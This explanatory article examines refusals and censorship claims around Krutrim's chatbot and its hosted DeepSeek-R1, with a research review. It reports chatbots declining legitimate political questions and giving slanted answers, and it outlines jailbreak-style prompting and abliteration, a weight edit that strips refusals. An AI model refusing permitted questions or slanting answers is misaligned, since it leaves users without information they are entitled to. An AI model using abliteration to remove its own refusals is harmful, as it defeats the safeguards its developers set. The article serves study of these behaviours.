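# Content restrictions and censorship allegations around Krutrim's AI assistant

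## What was Krutrim's assistant, and how can such a system be made to refuse?

Bhavish Aggarwal, who also leads the ride-hailing firm Ola and the scooter maker Ola Electric, announced the Indian artificial intelligence company Krutrim in late 2023. The company opened a chatbot, also named Krutrim, to the public in February 2024 and replaced it with a more ambitious assistant, Kruti, in June 2025. People who tried the chatbot reported that it would not answer questions about Indian politicians, government controversies or Ola's own scooters, and some called this censorship. In 2025 the company also ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, on its own servers and sold access to it, which raised the question of whether the model still censored its answers as it did in China.

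Both episodes concern refusals, which are replies that decline or deflect a question instead of answering it. A refusal can have several different technical causes, and some of them don't involve anyone deciding to keep a topic off limits.

### From chatbot to cloud company

Aggarwal presented Krutrim as a national project. According to Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, he wanted to take on OpenAI in models, Nvidia in chips and Microsoft in data centres. This ambition is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds or runs itself to avoid depending on foreign providers. Investors put in $50 million in January 2024 at a valuation of $1 billion, and the chatbot's public beta followed a month later. In *Say hello to Kruti*, the launch post for the chatbot's successor, Krutrim conceded that the chatbot had been prone to "industry errors like hallucinations and limited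 context windows", but did not mention refusals. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and the context window is the amount of text it can take in at once.

A second model, Krutrim-2, came out in early 2025, according to AI Directory's *Krutrim shifts from AI models to cloud services India*. It had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On 12 June 2025, Krutrim released Kruti, which combined Krutrim-2 with several open models from other developers and could book cabs, order food and pay bills. The launch post advertised that users would no longer have to guess which model to pick. The mix of models complicates any complaint about a refusal, because the reply might have come from Krutrim's own model or from another developer's.

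Few people used the assistant. By 13 December 2025 the app had a little over 100,000 downloads on Google Play, Outlook Business reported, while ChatGPT had more than 110 million users in India that September. Krutrim pulled the app from the app stores in April 2026, according to AIChief's *India's first GenAI unicorn shifts to cloud services*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reports that Kruti's own address showed a "site not found" notice, while a message on Ola's website said the service would return soon. Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* treats the withdrawal as a shutdown.

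Krutrim then became a provider of AI cloud services, renting computing power and tools to other firms, as Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reported on 5 May 2026. Rediff mentions a pause in chip design, and Inc42 reports that work on language models was paused too. Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* (2026) describes a move away from building both chips and models. According to Inc42's sources, staff numbers had already dropped from more than 550 in August 2025 to roughly 150 or 160 in March 2026. HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026), citing The Economic Times, reports another cut of 20 to 25 people in product and engineering at the end of July.

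Kruti replaced the chatbot and then went offline itself, so nobody can now put the disputed questions to either service as it was. Krutrim did publish some of its models, including their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. A downloaded copy should show any refusal that was trained into those weights, but it would not show one that came from software around the model.

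### Where a refusal can arise

When a user sends a question to a chat service, software may screen it first. The service then combines the question with instructions the operator wrote beforehand, and often with passages from a web search, and sends the whole text to the model, which writes an answer piece by piece. Software may screen the answer too. Any of these steps can cause a refusal, as can the model's earlier training.

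A language model learns by predicting the next word across a huge amount of text. If that text contains little about an event, the model usually gives a vague or false answer, because nothing at this stage of training teaches it to decline. *Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its first model, reports that after basic fine-tuning the model gave users false facts on around 33% of factual questions. Gaps in the data can therefore explain a chatbot that gets Indian politics wrong, but they are a poor explanation for one that politely declines to answer.

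Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples to change its behavior, is a more likely source of refusals. If enough of those examples show a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse politely. The user sees a fluent apology whose wording may change from one attempt to the next. These refusals tend to be inconsistent. The model may answer a question in one phrasing but decline it in another phrasing or language, and it may decline harmless questions that resemble the ones in its examples. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, any copy of those weights keeps the behavior, including one running on another company's servers.

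A failed web search can look like censorship. Krutrim's chatbot searched the web and passed the results to the model, which its makers had trained to answer factual questions strictly from those passages. If the search returned nothing useful, the model was supposed to abstain. The assistant would then say it had no information, perhaps even about a widely reported event, but might answer the same question a day later if the search found something better. An operator could also cause this deliberately by limiting which sites the search covers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

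Hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, are text that the operator places before the user's question and the user never sees. One line telling the model to avoid discussing elections or rival brands is enough to make it refuse. The model writes the refusal in its own words and responds to the meaning of the question, so replacing a politician's name with a nickname may not get around it. Users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore such an instruction or to reveal it. The operator can change the text in minutes, so a chatbot that refuses a question on Monday and answers it on Tuesday has probably not been retrained.

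A service filter is software outside the model that blocks or replaces questions or answers without changing the model's weights. It either matches text against a list of words or runs a second, smaller model as a classifier. Users typically see the same sentence every time, which may appear at once or may replace an answer already partly displayed. A crude word filter blocks any question that contains a listed word, so if a minister's name is on the list, a question about the minister's birthplace fails just as a question about a scandal does.

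None of these signs is conclusive. A heavily trained model can repeat the same apology word for word, and a filter can use a model to vary its wording. A tester with access to the service can infer much more than someone with a single screenshot, by repeating a question, rewording it, changing its language and swapping the names. If the developer has published the model's weights, the tester can also run the same model outside the service.

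### What Krutrim published about its training

The company's paper describes the 7-billion-parameter model behind the first chatbot, so it is directly relevant to the 2024 reports but only loosely relevant to Kruti. Kallappa and colleagues trained the model on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including hundreds of billions from Indian-language text. They then fine-tuned it in several rounds, three of which could teach it to refuse.

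The earliest was instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests and hold a conversation. The paper's list of tasks includes translation, summarising, coding and "Safety around Sensitive Topics", which aims for "appropriate responses on sensitive subjects". The paper doesn't specify which subjects are sensitive. The team also took the model's internal representations of prompts from four categories, one of them safety, and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. The categories were mixed together after the first stage of training but formed separate clusters after fine-tuning. Such maps distort distances, so this is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the model having learned to distinguish safety questions from factual ones. It is unknown where the model would have placed a factual question about a politician.

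A further round of training addressed the false answers. Besides the 33% failure rate on factual questions, the team had found that the model accepted false premises in around 14% of questions designed to trip it up. They trained it to answer only from the sources supplied, to point out ambiguity or error in a question, and to decline when the sources contained no answer, which is a deliberate refusal with a legitimate purpose.

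Last came preference training, by a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced under the name Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The training data consist of a question and two answers, one marked better. Kallappa and colleagues used about 20,000 examples on safety topics, and they report enlarging the data in later phases to cover other alignment topics. For each pair, the method adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

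$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a copy of the model frozen before this stage, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, which Krutrim set to 0.1, controls how far training moves the model.

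In an invented example, the question asks for the main criticisms of a minister, the preferred answer is a polite refusal, and the rejected answer lists the criticisms. At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the list by 3, the bracket becomes 5, $\beta$ times the bracket is 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. The odds of the refusal against the list have grown about 148-fold ($e^5$), yet the pair still carries about three quarters of its original weight in the next update. With $\beta$ at 1, the same change would have reduced the loss to 0.007, and the pair would have little effect on later updates. A low $\beta$ thus lets the model move far from its starting point, while Krutrim's low learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, keeps each step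 small.

These are ordinary settings, and nothing in them is political. If the two answers were swapped, the same formula would train the model to list the criticisms. The result depends on which answer the developer marks as better, and the paper doesn't reproduce the 20,000 examples. It states that DPO keeps the model close to the "values and preferences of its intended audience", but that describes the goal. The closest it comes to evidence is a sample exchange with a caption that calls the model unbiased between religions and castes. It reports no test on political questions and mentions neither hidden instructions nor a service filter. Their absence from the paper is weak evidence that the chatbot lacked them, since there is little reason for a paper about a model to describe the software around it.

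The paper does report one test related to abstention. The team took real factual questions from users, added categories for ambiguous or mistaken questions and for requests to generate text, and had its own data taggers mark each response as good, bad or refrained. They compared the chatbot's launch version with a later one and with two unnamed conversational search engines. The first two columns below are from the paper; the third is the remainder, assuming the three labels cover every response.

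| System | Good | Bad | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim, launch version | 68.67% | 18.93% | 12.40% |
| Krutrim, later version | 79.13% | 7.47% | 13.40% |
| Search engine 1 | 80.87% | 19.17% | −0.04% |
| Search engine 2 | 77.43% | 6.13% | 16.44% |

The first search engine's figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so at least one of them is slightly off, but the engine evidently almost never abstained. Krutrim's errors fell by about 11.5 points between versions, its accuracy rose by about 10.5, and its abstentions rose by one. On these figures, the later version's improvement did not come mainly from abstaining more, though some questions may have moved from answered to refused while others moved the opposite way. The "refrained" label is also broader than refusal, because it includes replies that gave no relevant information.

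The results are not broken down by subject. If at most about one in eight test questions were political, a chatbot that refused all the political ones could have produced the same numbers.

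## Which questions did Krutrim's chatbot refuse, and how did the company respond?

Reports of refusals came in two bursts, the first after the chatbot's launch on 26 February 2024 and the second around the end of January 2025, when the sudden popularity of the Chinese developer DeepSeek led people to check which subjects chatbots wouldn't discuss.

### The first weeks of the beta

Krutrim promoted the chatbot partly for its Indian outlook, with a website that promised "an Indian ethos, natively", according to Firstpost's *What is Krutrim AI, India's ChatGPT alternative?* (2024). Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* reports that a government minister had just accused Google's Gemini of breaking Indian rules with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The accusation gave any company launching a chatbot in India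 that week reason to be nervous about how it answered questions about Modi.

CDO Magazine's *Kutrim AI Chatbot* (2024) reported that the chatbot tended to avoid queries containing "specific keywords" related to figures such as Modi and Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party. The magazine gave no example of a question or reply and didn't say who had done the testing, so this is weak evidence. If the description is right, it suggests that the service used a filter that matched words. A list with politicians from both sides would also suggest that the company was more interested in avoiding trouble than in protecting the government.

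A day earlier, though, the chatbot had discussed Indian politics fairly freely with a newspaper. According to Financial Express' *Krutrim AI rates itself 7/10 on political neutrality* (2024), the chatbot linked Modi's party, the BJP, to the rise of Hindu nationalism and rated religious polarisation in India at around 6 or 7 on a scale of 1 to 10. News Arena India's *Ola's AI platform Krutrim emerges as India's first unicorn in generative AI* (2024) quoted more of the answer, which also blamed political rhetoric and "the influence of certain religious figures". A blanket ban on Indian politics would have blocked that answer, but a filter for leaders' names would have allowed it if the question named no leader.

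Other early testers also got answers on contentious subjects. In Geekflare's *What Is Krutrim AI*, a comparison of three chatbots, Krutrim's gave a short reply about the Ukraine-Russia crisis. It also described Mahatma Gandhi's most distinctive trait, so if a filter was blocking questions about Rahul Gandhi at the time, it was probably not matching the surname alone. The Mobile Indian's *Krutrim AI Chatbot Replicates The Same Reply* asked the chatbot whether Elon Musk or Hitler had harmed society more and got the same noncommittal reply that had embarrassed Google.

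Bhavish Aggarwal promoted one of the chatbot's contentious answers by posting screenshots that compared it with ChatGPT's. Krutrim's chatbot answered that India was a country before British rule, while ChatGPT answered that it was not a single unified country in the modern sense. Aditya Mukherjee, a historian at Jawaharlal Nehru University, told Scroll that Krutrim's answer was wrong.

The headline in Financial Express came from another exchange, in which the chatbot gave itself 7 out of 10 for political neutrality. The score isn't a measurement, because a language model asked to rate itself doesn't check its past answers for slant or test itself on new questions. It writes a number that is likely to follow such a question, given its training, and 7 is roughly what a modest person would say. A chatbot that refused every question about one party could give itself the same score. There is also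 no agreed scale for political neutrality. A year later Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, was still calling for a clear and consistent definition. The number might also change on a second attempt, because chatbot replies have randomness built in, as Pranesh Prakash of Yale Law School's Information Society Project pointed out to Scroll.

To measure neutrality, a tester would write matched questions that differ only in the party or politician they name, ask the chatbot each one many times, and compare the answers and refusal rates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a partial version of this test, in which researchers gave chatbots two political quizzes and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. No comparable test of Krutrim's chatbot has turned up.

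### The OpenAI problem

The best early evidence of a deliberate topic block concerns OpenAI, not politics. Within days of the launch, users noticed that the chatbot named OpenAI as its creator, and some suspected that it was a renamed ChatGPT. Pratik Desai, who founded the farming chatbot KissanAI, suggested on X that Krutrim could fix this with DPO or by replacing mentions of OpenAI in its training data. Krutrim told Desai, "You are correct about the approach", and blamed "a data leakage issue" in an open-source dataset it had used for fine-tuning, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola's Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator*. The magazine spelled out DPO as "Differential Privacy Optimization", but Desai almost certainly meant Direct Preference Optimization, the preference training that Krutrim's paper describes.

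About a week after the launch, Analytics India Magazine tested the chatbot and concluded in *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Chatbot is High on Hallucinations* that Krutrim had programmed it not to discuss OpenAI, OpenAI's models or rivals such as Llama. This is an inference, since outside testers can't see the programming. It is a good one, though, because the chatbot had already given an embarrassing answer on this subject, and the company had just publicly agreed on how to train that answer away.

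The leak may also explain some of the refusals. A dataset in which the assistant introduces itself as OpenAI's product probably contains conversations copied from ChatGPT, including some in which ChatGPT declined to answer. Krutrim's chatbot could have learned from these to refuse certain questions without anyone at the company choosing the topics, though this would not explain why it recommended Ola's websites.

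### The Telegraph Online's three questions

*Everyone's asking DeepSeek tough questions. Spare a thought for Indian Krutrim AI* (Bose, 2025), published by the Indian news site The Telegraph Online on 30 January 2025, reports the most useful test because it gives both the questions and the replies. Bose asked the chatbot why India had slipped in the press freedom index during Modi's years in power, and "What are the criminal charges Union home minister Amit Shah was cleared of?" Both questions drew the same reply, which began "I'm sorry, but my current knowledge is limited on this topic" and ended by inviting a different question. Bose adds that questions about Modi also got a standardised reply, but doesn't list those questions.

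Bose then asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire. This time the chatbot recommended the Ola Cabs and Ola Electric websites, "or any other trusted source", for information about "any service, product, people or any other questions about the company".

That wording is far too broad for a question about fires. It reads like a reply Krutrim prepared, or trained into the model, for questions about Ola in general. Such a reply has an ordinary commercial purpose. Users of an Ola-backed chatbot were bound to ask about late cabs and refunds, which it couldn't sort out, and the reply directed them to the websites for "personalized support." But the same reply sends a scooter owner worried about fires to the scooter's manufacturer. This protects Ola's business, whether or not anyone designed the reply with fires in mind.

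Restrictions on what the chatbot says about its sister company's products are a separate matter from the political refusals. A company has a direct financial interest in those product answers, whereas it would restrict answers about Amit Shah mostly for fear of angering officials or customers. Good evidence of one restriction is therefore only weak evidence of the other.

In October 2024, at least, nothing reliably stopped the chatbot from criticising Aggarwal, the head of the company. That month the comedian Kunal Kamra posted a picture of Ola scooters gathering dust outside a service centre, and Aggarwal replied with a jibe about Kamra's "failed comedy career". An X user asked Krutrim's chatbot for public relations advice on the quarrel. NewsX's *Ola CEO's Sarcastic Jibe at Kunal Kamra Criticised by Krutrim* reported that the chatbot called Aggarwal's tone "confrontational and dismissive"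 and recommended empathy, along with refunds or exchanges for customers. The request may not have triggered the stock reply about Ola because it didn't look much like a customer's query, or Krutrim may have added that reply later.

### Questions that broke the terms of use

Another complaint spread through a LinkedIn post by Chirag Gupta, an executive at the Indian car website CarWale. IT Voice's *Ola's Krutrim AI Faces Backlash Over Censorship and Performance Issues* reports that the chatbot refused to answer or gave heavily censored answers when Gupta asked about Ola scooters catching fire and about political matters. This account is second-hand and quotes neither Gupta nor the chatbot's replies. Candid.Technology's *Is Krutrim good enough to lead India into the AI age?* lists similar complaints and adds a question about Modi's involvement in the Gujarat riots, the 2002 communal violence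 in the state he then governed. The rest of its list matches Bose's three questions so closely that it may come from his test, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

IT Voice also reports that several users saw messages that their questions violated the terms of use. If so, the chatbot had at least one more way of declining questions. A lack of information would not explain a message about breaking a rule. A service filter is a likelier source, though there are other possibilities.

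It's hard to see which rule the questions could have broken. Krutrim's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), which cover the company's cloud platform, not the chatbot, prohibit illegal, harmful and abusive uses. Harmful content includes material that "may spread misinformation", and the company decides what counts as harmful "in our sole discretion". The terms don't mention politics, politicians or Ola's products. If the chatbot's own terms were similar, a question about a minister's court record would have broken them only because Krutrim decided it did.

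### Did the chatbot simply not know?

Krutrim's chatbot made so many errors that lack of knowledge should be seriously considered as an explanation for its refusals. Bose collected errors from its launch week, including a claim that the West Indies won the 1983 Cricket World Cup, which India won. When a user's question implied that China had won, the chatbot agreed and added that China had beaten Australia. It also said that Hillary Clinton won a US presidential election in 2014, when none was held. In early 2025, Candid.Technology gave it two arithmetic problems. One seemed to break it, and it answered the other with 4 instead of 6.

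These failures show that the model was weak, but also that it usually made up an answer when it lacked the correct one. Its polite reply that it had limited knowledge about Amit Shah doesn't fit that pattern, since the same chatbot invented a cricket final.

Most of the invented answers date from launch week. Krutrim later trained its model to decline when a web search returned nothing, and the later version abstained on about 13% of factual questions in the company's own test, according to Kallappa and colleagues. If Krutrim used one fixed sentence for failed searches, two unrelated failures would produce identical replies. The matching wording suggests that the model wasn't writing each apology from scratch, but it doesn't show what triggered the apology.

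The chatbot abstained on about 13% of the company's test questions. If Bose's two political questions were similar to those and independent of each other, the chance that both would draw an abstention is roughly $0.134^2 \approx 0.018$, or a bit under 2%. This suggests that ignorance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the estimate is unreliable. "Why" questions with a contested premise are harder than average. More importantly, Bose may have reported only the failures, and a reporter who tried 20 questions would expect $20 \times 0.134 \approx 2.7$ abstentions from ignorance alone. Bose doesn't say how many other questions the chatbot handled, or whether the same question got the same reply twice.

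The subjects of the questions are better evidence that ignorance wasn't the reason. India's press freedom ranking and the case against Shah had both been in the news for years, so a working web search should have found something. Ignorance is even less likely to explain the standard reply to questions about Modi, since few living people appear more often in Indian text. Krutrim also hosted a version of DeepSeek-R1, a different model, which wouldn't say who Modi was, according to Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI*.

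A few control questions could have explained much about the refusals while the chatbot was still running, but none of the published tests includes them. An obscure question with no political content, such as the population of a small town, would have shown whether the chatbot gave the same apology whenever it lacked an answer. A question about press freedom in another country would have shown whether it avoided the topic altogether or only when asked about India.

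Krutrim probably restricted political questions on purpose, but a handful of prompts and screenshots can't prove this or show exactly what it restricted. The evidence that its reply about Ola was prepared is stronger, even though it comes from a single exchange, because the wording reads as scripted. Krutrim was not unusual in avoiding Indian politics. By March 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini had both adapted to Indian sensitivities by avoiding religion and politics, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*.

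### What Krutrim said

At the launch, Aggarwal said there would be some hallucinations, "but much lower for Indian contexts than other global platforms", and promised that the team would work overtime to fix them, CDO Magazine reported. Krutrim warned in the chatbot's terms of use that its output might be incomplete, incorrect or offensive and didn't necessarily reflect the company's views. In a statement quoted by Analytics India Magazine, the company also acknowledged that its training data was limited and could lead to "occasional inaccuracies or biases". The mention of bias comes closest to addressing the complaints about politics. Otherwise, these statements are about wrong or offensive answers and don't explain why the chatbot refused some questions.

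Krutrim could respond quickly and specifically when it wanted to, as it did when its chatbot named OpenAI as its creator. But the fix didn't last. The chatbot made the same error in Gupta's session, and TelecomLive's *Ola's Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* noted that the company was facing the same controversy for a second year.

There is no known direct reply from Krutrim to the censorship reports. It didn't publicly confirm a list of restricted topics, deny having one, or explain the message about the terms of use. In the launch post for Kruti, Krutrim wrote that it had listened to all the feedback, "good and bad", but it didn't include refusals among the faults it admitted. One heading in the post read "All your questions get answered here". There is also no known published test of Kruti on political questions, and the chatbot's results can't be assumed to apply to Kruti because it ran on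 different models.

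## Did the DeepSeek model that Krutrim hosted keep its Chinese censorship?

On 28 January 2025, DeepSeek's own chatbot would not give the location of Arunachal Pradesh, a state in north-eastern India that China claims. It replied "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" and suggested talking about something else, according to Republic World's *'Let's Talk About Something Else' Says DeepSeek R1 on Arunachal Pradesh Query* (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all described the state.

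Gowaal Padavi raised the complaint in India's parliament. In *Regarding DeepSeek AI Technology*, Padavi said that DeepSeek had confirmed that Uttar Pradesh and Andhra Pradesh belonged to India but would not say the same of Arunachal Pradesh. This is a better test than most because the answers about the first two states show that the chatbot could answer such questions and refused only for the place that China claims. Padavi wanted the government to ban such technology and India to build its own AI.

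Krutrim planned to use DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's app. The worry was that the censorship would come along with the model.

### Indian servers, Chinese weights

On 31 January Aggarwal announced that Krutrim's cloud was offering DeepSeek models on Indian servers, arguing that India "can't be left behind in AI", according to Business Today's *'India can’t be left behind...'*. Microsoft and Amazon had announced a day earlier that they would host DeepSeek's models. On 11 February Krutrim added the full 671-billion-parameter R1, according to Aryan's *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim brings DeepSeek R1 to Indian developers*. Krutrim charged developers one rupee per million tokens for R1 in February, compared with 16.60 rupees for Llama-3-8B, a model with about an eightieth as many parameters, so the R1 price was plainly promotional.

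Aggarwal advised Indians to be cautious with the DeepSeek app. But India could use the open model to "leapfrog our own AI progress" if it ran securely on Indian servers, according to the post quoted in Outlook Business' *India Can Use DeepSeek Model to Leapfrog AI Progress*.

This argument is about user data, which goes to DeepSeek when people use its app but can stay in India when they use Krutrim's copy. Hosting the model in India doesn't change its weights, so the model keeps any slant that DeepSeek trained into them and loses only the filters around DeepSeek's own app. Colville complains in *China Chatbot 15* that companies hosting DeepSeek treat data security as the only concern and forget about "knowledge security", meaning whether the answers are true.

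An unmodified DeepSeek model hosted elsewhere should therefore refuse less often than DeepSeek's app but still repeat much of what it learned about Taiwan or Xinjiang. This is roughly what happened at another Indian company.

### The comparison with Yotta

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, compared the DeepSeek models hosted by Krutrim and Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company. Its article, by Alex Colville, probably dates from late February 2025, since it mentions Krutrim's launch and calls that month's Paris AI summit recent. The Lingua Sinica article about the model's refusal to say who Modi is reports the same test, so it isn't a second finding.

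Yotta had launched its chatbot, myShakti, on 4 February. Yotta presented it as an answer to the IT minister's call to host DeepSeek in India, and its chief executive, Sunil Gupta (2025), in *myShakti*, promised "unrestricted, transparent responses". myShakti ran on a smaller DeepSeek model than the full R1 that Krutrim used. The researchers therefore used the original versions of both models as controls, running them on third-party platforms instead of DeepSeek's own servers. They asked each question twice because a model's answers vary.

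The article describes the results in prose. Arranged by subject, they look like this, with "original R1" standing for what the article variously calls the original or Chinese version:

| Subject | Original R1 | Krutrim's R1 | Yotta's myShakti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of China | Refused | Detailed answers | Beijing's line on Xinjiang and Taiwan |
| India–China border | Areas claimed by both belong to China | Both countries claim the area and jointly occupy it | Inconsistent |
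| Modi | Detailed answers | Refused, even on who he is | Full list of criticisms |
| India's fall in the press freedom index | Critical answer | Refused | Answered about China when the question named no country |

MyShakti described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as one of "significant achievement and progress". It sometimes repeated the claim that Demchok, a disputed sector of the Himalayan border, had been Chinese since ancient times, and sometimes placed it in the Indian region of Ladakh. The researchers found that MyShakti's answers read the same as the unmodified control's, and concluded that Yotta hadn't retrained the model. MyShakti also listed criticisms of Modi, including an "authoritarian" leadership style.

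Krutrim's version discussed China in detail, but responded to questions about Modi, or about controversies during his time in office, with "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response."

The original R1, used as the control, answered questions about Modi in detail, so this restriction must have entered somewhere between DeepSeek's published weights and Krutrim's users. The control matters most for this refusal because training a model to protect the Chinese government could also have taught it to protect governments in general.

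### What Krutrim could have changed

The China Media Project concluded that Krutrim's coders "seem to have adapted DeepSeek's architecture specifically". This is unlikely if "architecture" has its technical meaning, the arrangement of a model's layers and the connections between them. DeepSeek trained the weights to work in one arrangement, so changing it would risk breaking the model, and there are much easier ways to make a model refuse. The project may have used the word loosely to mean the whole system that determines what users see.

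Its best evidence is a comparison with Krutrim's own model, V2, which gave critical answers about India's decline in the press freedom index. Krutrim's R1 refused the same question. A filter on all of Krutrim's models would have blocked both, so the restriction seems to have applied to R1 in particular. That supports the word "specifically", but not "architecture", because Krutrim could attach a filter or a hidden instruction to only one model. It also counts against a single company-wide policy on political questions. Only weeks earlier, Krutrim's chatbot had refused a question about press freedom from The Telegraph Online. Krutrim may have been more careful with a Chinese model that politicians were already denouncing, but this is a guess.

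A service filter that matched Modi's name could explain everything the article reports about him, including the refusal to say who he is. The stock reply, "I do not have a fully formed response", also fits this explanation, because it sounds much more like a message that software shows when it has no answer to display than a language model declining to discuss a politician. Questions about the press freedom index needn't contain Modi's name, so to block them the filter would have needed a longer list of terms or a classifier that recognised the subject.

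But a filter couldn't have produced the border answer, because blocking software can remove a sentence that calls the territory Chinese but can't write a new one that describes the area as claimed and jointly occupied by both countries. To get that answer reliably, Krutrim would have had to change the model's input or train it further. One line about the border in the system prompt would be enough. Passages from a web search could have the same effect, as could fine-tuning on examples with the preferred description.

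Of these explanations, a hidden instruction would have required the least work. Krutrim could have written one in an afternoon, covering both how the model should describe the border and which Indian subjects it should avoid. Retraining a model with 671 billion parameters is difficult and expensive. It was possible in the time available, since an American company released a retrained R1 that same month, but Aggarwal wrote in his post about deploying R1 and didn't mention altering it.

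The detailed answers on China are harder to interpret than the border answer. Krutrim may have got them without changing the model, because a copy of R1 outside DeepSeek's app also lacks the app's filter. The controls should have settled this, but the article switches between "the Chinese original", "the original version" and "the Chinese version" without saying which answers came from the third-party platforms and which, if any, from DeepSeek's own service. If the refusals on China came from DeepSeek's service, anyone who downloaded the weights might get the same detailed answers as Krutrim.

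R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. If Krutrim's version reasoned about Modi and then apologised, the model probably produced the refusal, or at least had an instruction to refuse. If the apology appeared at once with no reasoning, a filter is more likely. The article doesn't report which happened, or whether the researchers used a chat page or the developer interface. The two may have had different instructions.

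The project also published no list of prompts, so nobody can count how many questions support each finding. Two attempts per question is very few. If an unaltered model gave Beijing's line on the border half the time, for example, two attempts would miss it in one case out of four, and myShakti's changing answers about Demchok show that such variation occurs. Two refusals in two attempts are statistically compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true refusal rate of only 22%, since $0.224^2 \approx 0.05$. The findings on Modi are stronger because they cover several questions. If the attempts were independent and ten different questions were refused both times, the lower limit would be about 86%.

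The test also describes only one moment, and a host can change a filter or a system prompt at any time. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit*, published in June 2025, says more cautiously that Ola "appeared to adapt" R1 to suit India's information controls. *Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, is firmer and lists India among "documented cases" of local adaptation. The February test documents that the answers differed, but how Krutrim made them differ, and whose wishes it was following, is inference.

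There is no known response from Krutrim to the test. The original article includes no comment from the company and no mention of a request for one. The simplest way to check whether anyone had retrained the model would be to compare the weights Krutrim served with those DeepSeek published, but that requires Krutrim's files.

### How much censorship the weights contain

When R1 came out, many people thought its censorship was in the app rather than the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) states that censorship "appears not to be present when the model is run locally". If so, Krutrim would have removed it just by hosting the model.

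Some of DeepSeek's censorship is applied by its own service, outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own developer interface in February and March 2025. In some cases the interface returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The model itself is unlikely to have written that message, so there is no reason to expect it from a copy running in an Indian data centre.

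But the weights have their own restrictions. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in locally run copies, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. This suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's later training rather than the model it was built on. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it used only prompts that R1 censors.

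*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises this research as showing that the behaviour also appears in more than one language and passes to models distilled from R1. Distillation means training one model on another's output, usually to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A company that uses a distilled model can therefore inherit DeepSeek's restrictions without running R1 itself.

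*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that when a 70-billion-parameter R1 model refused to answer, it often ended its reasoning as soon as it began. The researchers call this thought suppression. Only 60% of the cases they flagged on this basis were refusals, and when they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused just three. Even so, the model was more likely to refuse when the reasoning was missing than when it was complete. Hosts such as Krutrim can choose how a model's reply begins, so a host that always makes R1 reason first might get fewer refusals on China from the same weights, without any political intention.

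Other researchers have looked for the slant inside the model itself, where no app filter is involved. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with Beijing's positions, in a version of DeepSeek-R1 and in Alibaba's Qwen3. To test its effect, the researchers turned the feature up and down in 17 steps while the model answered questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet. Another model graded the answers for censorship and agreement with the Chinese government.

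### Why removing refusals doesn't remove the slant

Since the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to take the censorship out. One popular method, called abliteration, relies on the finding that refusals often depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. If $h$ is the list of numbers representing the text at some point in the model and $r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the method replaces $h$ with

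$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

so that nothing remains along $r$. Developers can build the same subtraction permanently into the weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applied this to censored Chinese models, because their refusals on political subjects resemble the refusals that dangerous requests set off, and followed it with light fine-tuning to repair any damage.

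Abliteration makes a model less likely to refuse a question, but it doesn't add to its knowledge of Taiwan. The China Media Project found that an "uncensored" R1 would discuss the island freely but say it had been part of China "since ancient times". This may be worse for users than a refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing.

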